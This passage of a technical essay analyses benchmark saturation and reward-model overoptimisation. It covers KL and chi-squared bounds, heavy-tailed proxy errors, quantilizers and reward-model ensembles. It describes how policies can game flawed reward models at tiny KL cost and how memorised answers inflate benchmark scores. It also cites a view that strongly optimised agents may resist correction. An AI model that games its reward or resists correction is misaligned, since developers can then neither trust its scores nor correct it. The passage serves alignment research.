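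A tie on the index also doesn't guarantee equal performance at work. Suppose the index had a correlation of 0.90 with performance on Epoch's tasks across a wide pool of models, and performance had a standard deviation of 20 points. Under the normal model, the difference in performance between two models with identical index scores would have a standard deviation of about 12 points. Any measured difference is also uncertain because there are few tasks. The October round had 11, and if the difference between two models has a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, its average over 11 tasks has a standard error of 7.5 points.

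Part of such a difference may be predictable, however, because the index adds up abilities that the work uses in different proportions. GPT-6 Astra had led Fable 5.1 overall because of its mathematics score, but trailed it 164 to 167 on software engineering. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, found a similar pattern on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. Buyers who need a model for programming should look at the programming score, but there may be no benchmark for graphic design.

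### Saturated and misleading benchmarks

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. It is misleading when a high score doesn't indicate the ability people think the benchmark measures. The two faults are easy to confuse because both lead people to abandon a benchmark.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. That tier is saturated, but the score was not misleading about the model's ability, since GPT-6 Astra had also helped to solve open problems in mathematics. In 2024, SWE-bench Verified was far from saturated, but its scores were misleading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the tests on only about a third of METR's problems, and maintainers would have rejected many of the solutions that passed.

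Harder questions fix saturation but not a task gap, since a harder programming problem can still have tests that don't measure code quality.

Continued selection on a saturated benchmark can also produce misleading scores. Suppose 2% of a benchmark's official answers are wrong. A model that always answers correctly scores 98%, and a model can score higher only by giving some of the wrong answers. A few might match by chance, but a model that has memorised the official answers will match them all. Higher scores are therefore evidence of ability only up to 98%, after which they are evidence of leakage.

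## How far a proxy can be pushed

Developers who know that a reward model is flawed can still use it if they limit how strongly they optimize against it. They usually limit K, the KL divergence from the starting model, either by capping it or by subtracting βK from the average M. How well this protects U depends on the tails of the error distribution, and limiting other measures of distance protects U better.

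### What a KL budget guarantees

By the earlier bound, a policy at distance K can raise the average of a normal quantity with standard deviation σ by at most σ√(2K). Applying the same argument to the negative of the quantity shows that the policy can lower the average by at most the same amount. Mroueh proves both bounds for every quantity whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's.

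For U, the bound means that a policy at 2 nats can be at most two standard deviations worse than the starting model, whatever the reward model's errors. This is weak protection, because a response two standard deviations below average is worse than about 98% of responses. For tails between normal and exponential, Mroueh's bound has an extra term cK, where c is larger for heavier tails.

The bound also applies to the error. If M is normal, reweighting raises its average by σ_M√(2K). If ξ is normal too, its average rises by at most σ_ξ√(2K), so U = M − ξ gains at least

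(σ_M − σ_ξ)√(2K)

If the error is uncorrelated with U and ρ is 0.90, then σ_M is 1.11 and σ_ξ is 0.48, in standard deviations of U. At 3.62 nats, U gains at least 1.7, compared with 2.4 if the error is independent of U. The lower bound doesn't require independence, but it does require the error's tails to stay normal even at extreme values. Even an exploit that makes up only one candidate in a million would break that condition if it overstated utility by 3 standard deviations.

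### How heavy tails defeat the budget

Kwa and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that if a quantity has a heavy tail, distributions exist that raise its average by any amount while keeping K arbitrarily small. Their Theorem 2 shows that if the tail is light, a limit on K also limits the average, and the change in the average shrinks to zero as K does.

Take an error that is independent of U, with P(ξ ≥ x) = 1/x³ for x above 1. Errors above 1,000 have a base probability of one in a billion and average 1,500. A policy that draws 1% of its outputs from this region, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the average M by about 15. The cost is

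K ≈ 0.01 · ln(0.01/10⁻⁹) + 0.99 · ln 0.99 ≈ 0.15 nats

Moving 0.001% of the probability to errors above a million also raises the average M by 15, but K is then just 0.0003 nats. Those errors are a billion times rarer in the base distribution, but K depends only on the logarithm of that rarity. The logarithm is multiplied by the probability that the policy produces such an error, which is now a thousand times smaller.

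U does not change in either case, because the error is independent of it. Even without independence, a light-tailed U could barely move with such a small budget. At 0.0003 nats, the average of a normal U can rise or fall by at most 0.024 standard deviations.

Theorem 3 extends the result to language models, which choose one token at a time. A model can match any distribution over complete responses by giving each next token its probability under that distribution, given the text so far. So if a reward model's scores on the base model's text have a heavy tail, some policy has a very large average M with K close to zero.

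Theorem 4 covers the favourable case. If U and ξ are independent and light-tailed and U has no upper limit, average U under reweighting rises without limit as β shrinks. The last step of the printed proof assumes what it should show, but a shorter argument works. The weight exp(M/β) is exp(U/β) times exp(ξ/β), and under independence the second factor does not affect the distribution of U. U therefore has the same distribution as if the developer had optimised U itself at the same β, though K is higher. But the tails must be lighter than every exponential, which the paper's definition of "light-tailed" does not ensure. If the error ξ has an exponential distribution, the weights have no finite average once β is small enough.

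#### Whether training finds such policies

Theorems 1 and 3 show that some policies have a high M, a tiny K and no gain in U, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues write that the outcome depends on the training dynamics. With a fixed penalty on K, they think M and K are more likely to both grow, which might let U grow too. With a cap on K, they expect U to end near its starting value. Once a policy exploits large errors, it can raise M most efficiently by making those errors larger, and it loses less M by giving up ordinary quality than by exploiting errors less often.

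Reinforcement learning can only reinforce outputs it samples, though. In the example, a run that samples ten million responses from the starting model has a 1% chance of producing an error above 1,000, and practically no chance of producing one above a million. The run would have to reach errors that large in stages, with moderately large errors leading to larger ones.

A ceiling on the reward removes the problem, because shifting a small amount of probability can then raise the average M only slightly. Researchers who trained agents on Atari games limited each change in score to between −1 and 1. Kwa and colleagues warn that a ceiling can create a new error when U has a heavy tail. For example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards may receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

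### The KL penalty in practice

Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a reward model of the same size, under penalties of different strengths. With a stronger penalty, U settled earlier but was the same at any given K as without a penalty, so the penalty acted like early stopping. But it also raised M at a given K, which widened the gap between M and U without improving the responses.

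They caution that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. Their algorithm also limits how far each update moves the policy away from its recent version. That built-in limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty, and they don't know why.

### A bound that starts from the correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues start from something a developer can estimate, the correlation ρ between M and U over what a base policy does. They measure distance by the chi-squared divergence:

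χ² = average, over candidates y drawn from π, of π(y)/π₀(y) − 1

This uses the probability ratio itself, where K uses its logarithm. To see why that helps, measure M and U in standard deviations from their base averages and write M = ρU + R. The remainder R has mean zero and variance 1 − ρ². Changing the policy from π₀ to π changes the average of R by the base average of (π/π₀ − 1)R, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits this to √χ² · √(1 − ρ²). Therefore

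gain in U ≥ (1/ρ) · (gain in M − √((1 − ρ²)χ²))

The bound allows any relation between error and utility, and any tail with a finite variance. For best-of-n with continuous scores, χ² is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). If M is normal and ρ is 0.90, the bound gives:

| n | Guaranteed gain in U | Gain in U if the error is normal and independent |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 1.38 |
| 50 | 0.11 | 2.02 |
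| 100 | −0.61 | 2.26 |

With such a proxy, a best-of-50 search cannot lower the average U. This guarantee ends before n = 60, and beyond that point the search may or may not lower the average U.

The χ² divergence also detects the policies that K misses. Moving 1% of the probability to errors above 1,000 gives a χ² of about 100,000. Moving 0.001% to errors above a million gives a χ² of 100 million, although K is about 500 times smaller than in the first case.

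Laidlaw and colleagues turn the bound into a training objective, M minus λ√χ², with λ equal to the standard deviation of M times √(1 − ρ²), so a better proxy needs a smaller penalty. For agents that act over many steps, they apply the penalty to visit frequencies rather than the choice of action in each state. An agent that gives a diabetic patient slightly less insulin at every step stays close to the base policy in each choice, but the patient's glucose soon leaves the healthy range.

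They tested this in five environments, four of them simulations and one a chatbot with a larger reward model as U. The table shows the median U over five runs:

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on visit frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
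| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

The evidence for penalising visit frequencies is stronger than the evidence for using χ². In the glucose simulation, a KL penalty on visit frequencies did almost as well as χ² (−48.9), and in the pandemic simulation the best result (−10.24) came from a KL penalty on the states visited. For a chatbot that gives a single response, visit frequencies and action probabilities are the same. In that setting, the difference between χ² and KL was smaller than the spread of the KL runs. These figures are for the best strength of each kind of penalty, which a developer could identify only by measuring U.

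### Quantilizers

The χ² bound needs a finite variance. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantilizer, whose guarantee needs only a finite average. The quantilizer, described in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), ranks actions by their expected M and picks one at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take. This is selection by threshold, used deliberately as a safety measure.

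No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. The expected value of any nonnegative loss therefore rises by a factor of at most 1/q, which is 10 for the top 10% and 100 for the top 1%. Taylor also shows that no other strategy with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected M.

If the cost is the error itself, the quantilizer's guarantee fits alongside the other two. The less a developer knows about ξ, the faster the worst case grows as selection tightens:

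| Known about ξ in the base distribution | Limit on its average after selection | Top 1% | Top one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average μ, never negative | μ/q | 100μ | 1,000,000μ |
| Standard deviation σ | σ√(1/q − 1) above the old average | 10σ | 1,000σ |
| Normal tails, standard deviation σ | σ√(2 ln(1/q)) above the old average | 3.0σ | 5.3σ |

All three limits hold however ξ depends on U.

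According to the forum post *when to use quantilization*, the guarantee requires a base distribution in which hidden costs are rare. People who write a reward function can overlook some possible failures, but not the ones they often commit themselves. If the base distribution already incurs a hidden cost half the time, a limit of ten times that cost gives no protection.

MIRI also reports that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. If a disaster requires ten particular actions in a row, an agent that chooses from the top 10% of actions each time can make it up to ten billion times as likely as it would be if people were acting. However, a quantilizer is less likely than other satisficing agents to hand its decisions to a maximiser if people seldom do so.

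### Combining proxies

Developers can also improve the proxy itself, for example by averaging several reward models. If k errors each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation r, the average has variance

(1/k²) · (kσ² + k(k − 1)rσ²) = σ²(r + (1 − r)/k)

With r = 0, four models reduce the variance to 0.25 of its original value. With r = 0.5, four models reduce it to 0.625 of that value, and adding more models can't reduce it below 0.5.

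Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, found that a panel of four reward models was equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation r of about 0.56 between the models' errors. But they measured those errors against another model instead of against U. That model's own mistakes count as errors shared by the whole panel, so the true r may be lower.

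Disagreement among the models in a panel doesn't reveal an error they all share. If every model overrates an answer by 3, that error adds no disagreement. Afrin and Shihab prove that such an error can never be identified from the scores alone, because adding any amount to U and subtracting it from every model's error leaves all the scores the same. Detecting it requires evidence about U other than the scores.

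Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a more optimistic result for a policy that optimises the average of k reward models. The gap between the U it reaches and the U it would have reached by optimising U directly shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. But they assume that the models are independent draws whose errors average zero on every response, which rules out shared error. They leave systematic bias to future work.

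Heavy tails make the method of combination matter more. The average of k independent power-law errors exceeds a large x mainly when one of them exceeds kx. The probability is about k · (kx)⁻ᵃ, so the tail is thinner but has the same exponent a. The median of five errors exceeds x only if at least three of them do, which has a probability of about 10x⁻³ᵃ. For a = 3:

| Combination of five errors | Chance of exceeding 100 | Tail exponent |
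|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 1 in a million | 3 |
| Average | About 1 in 25 million | 3 |
| Median | About 1 in 10¹⁷ | 9 |

Raising the exponent from 3 to 9 raises the factor at n = 512 from 0.125 to 0.5, by the earlier rule for how fast the best-of-n gain shrinks when U is bounded. But the median's advantage depends on the models' errors being independent, because an exploit that inflates the scores of three of the five models also inflates the median.

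#### Experiments with several models

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model to solve grade-school arithmetic problems, using the average verdict of four models as M. The four were the model being trained and three frozen models from different developers. M was smoother than with one evaluator, and accuracy improved at first. With longer training, accuracy fell while M kept rising.

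Best-of-n is an easier test for combined reward models, because it doesn't change the policy. Afrin and Shihab had a small model write 32 answers to each arithmetic problem and tested several ways of combining five reward models. On 120 test problems, 44 had at least one correct answer among the 32. The best single reward model picked a correct answer for 9 problems, the average of all five for 12, and the lowest of the five scores for 13. These differences are too small to show which method is best. Compared with the average single model, though, combining five raised the share of correct picks by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. It also clearly reduced how much the selected answer's score overstated U.

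Afrin and Shihab cite two earlier studies, by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues, that also found ensembles often reduce overoptimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues report that ensembles help more when their reward models already differ before fine-tuning than when they differ only in their fine-tuning, but that all members still share some failures.

### The case for a general limit

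Maier and colleagues argue that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation. Training never finds the exact optimum of its objective, because models, data and computation are finite. The objective also never fully captures what its developers want, so some error is inevitable. They think this error can grow along every dimension that M leaves unconstrained, so its tail is unlikely to be lighter than that of U. They therefore treat a fall in U as the plausible default under strong optimisation. They also expect strongly optimised agents to resist correction, so they think the damage could be irreversible. They propose stopping optimisation early enough to leave a safety margin, or restricting what the model can represent.

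Pushing M higher leaves U worse than in the starting model only if the error favours bad candidates. An inevitable error or a heavy tail does not show that this will happen. If the error is normal and independent of U, U never stops rising as M is pushed higher, even when the error is three times as wide as U. This contradicts the further claim by Maier and colleagues that avoiding the harmful outcome requires an error with a thinner tail than U.

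Theorem 4, which supports optimising the proxy further, also requires strong assumptions. Over everything the optimiser can reach, the error must be independent of U and have tails lighter than every exponential. Kwa and colleagues don't recommend unlimited optimisation, because they think real reward models violate independence. In the programming tests, the top-scoring answers were worse than average, which shows that some reward models do violate it.

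Between these positions is a limit set separately for each proxy. The ceiling from preference data is one example, since with C comparisons there is a K beyond which no further gain in U is possible. The χ² bound is another. Monteiro Paes and colleagues offer a third way to choose a stopping point, based on the counterpart for reweighting of the earlier pass-rate formula:

gain in U = Cov(U, exp(M/β)/Z)

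Here the covariance is over the base distribution and Z is the average of exp(M/β). A developer who can judge U on a sample of the starting model's responses can use this formula to predict U at any β before training. In their experiments, estimates of the gain in M typically stabilized with fewer than a thousand responses per prompt, though small values of β needed more. A thousand responses give little information about pressures beyond ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. The prediction also assumes ideal reweighting. Best-of-n came close to this ideal in their tests, but two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, fell well short of it.

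A single limit on optimisation for all systems would also need a unit. K is a poor one because, as Gao and colleagues note, a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little K. Their experiments give little support for restricting the model's capacity, since U peaked at almost the same K for a larger policy as for a smaller one. Capability may matter more for agents that plan, given the earlier result that a proxy that helps when optimised slightly can lead to catastrophe when a capable enough agent maximises it.

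Maier and colleagues' argument is strongest when the worst outcomes are very rare and very bad. Suppose that M and U are equal and uniform between 0 and 1, except that one candidate in a million has an M of 1 and a U of −1,000. A developer who judges a thousand candidates will almost certainly find a correlation of 1.00, and the χ² bound will appear to permit any amount of selection. The true correlation is 0.28, at which the bound rules out harm only up to best-of-3. Under best-of-n selection, the average U falls below its base value when n exceeds about 500.
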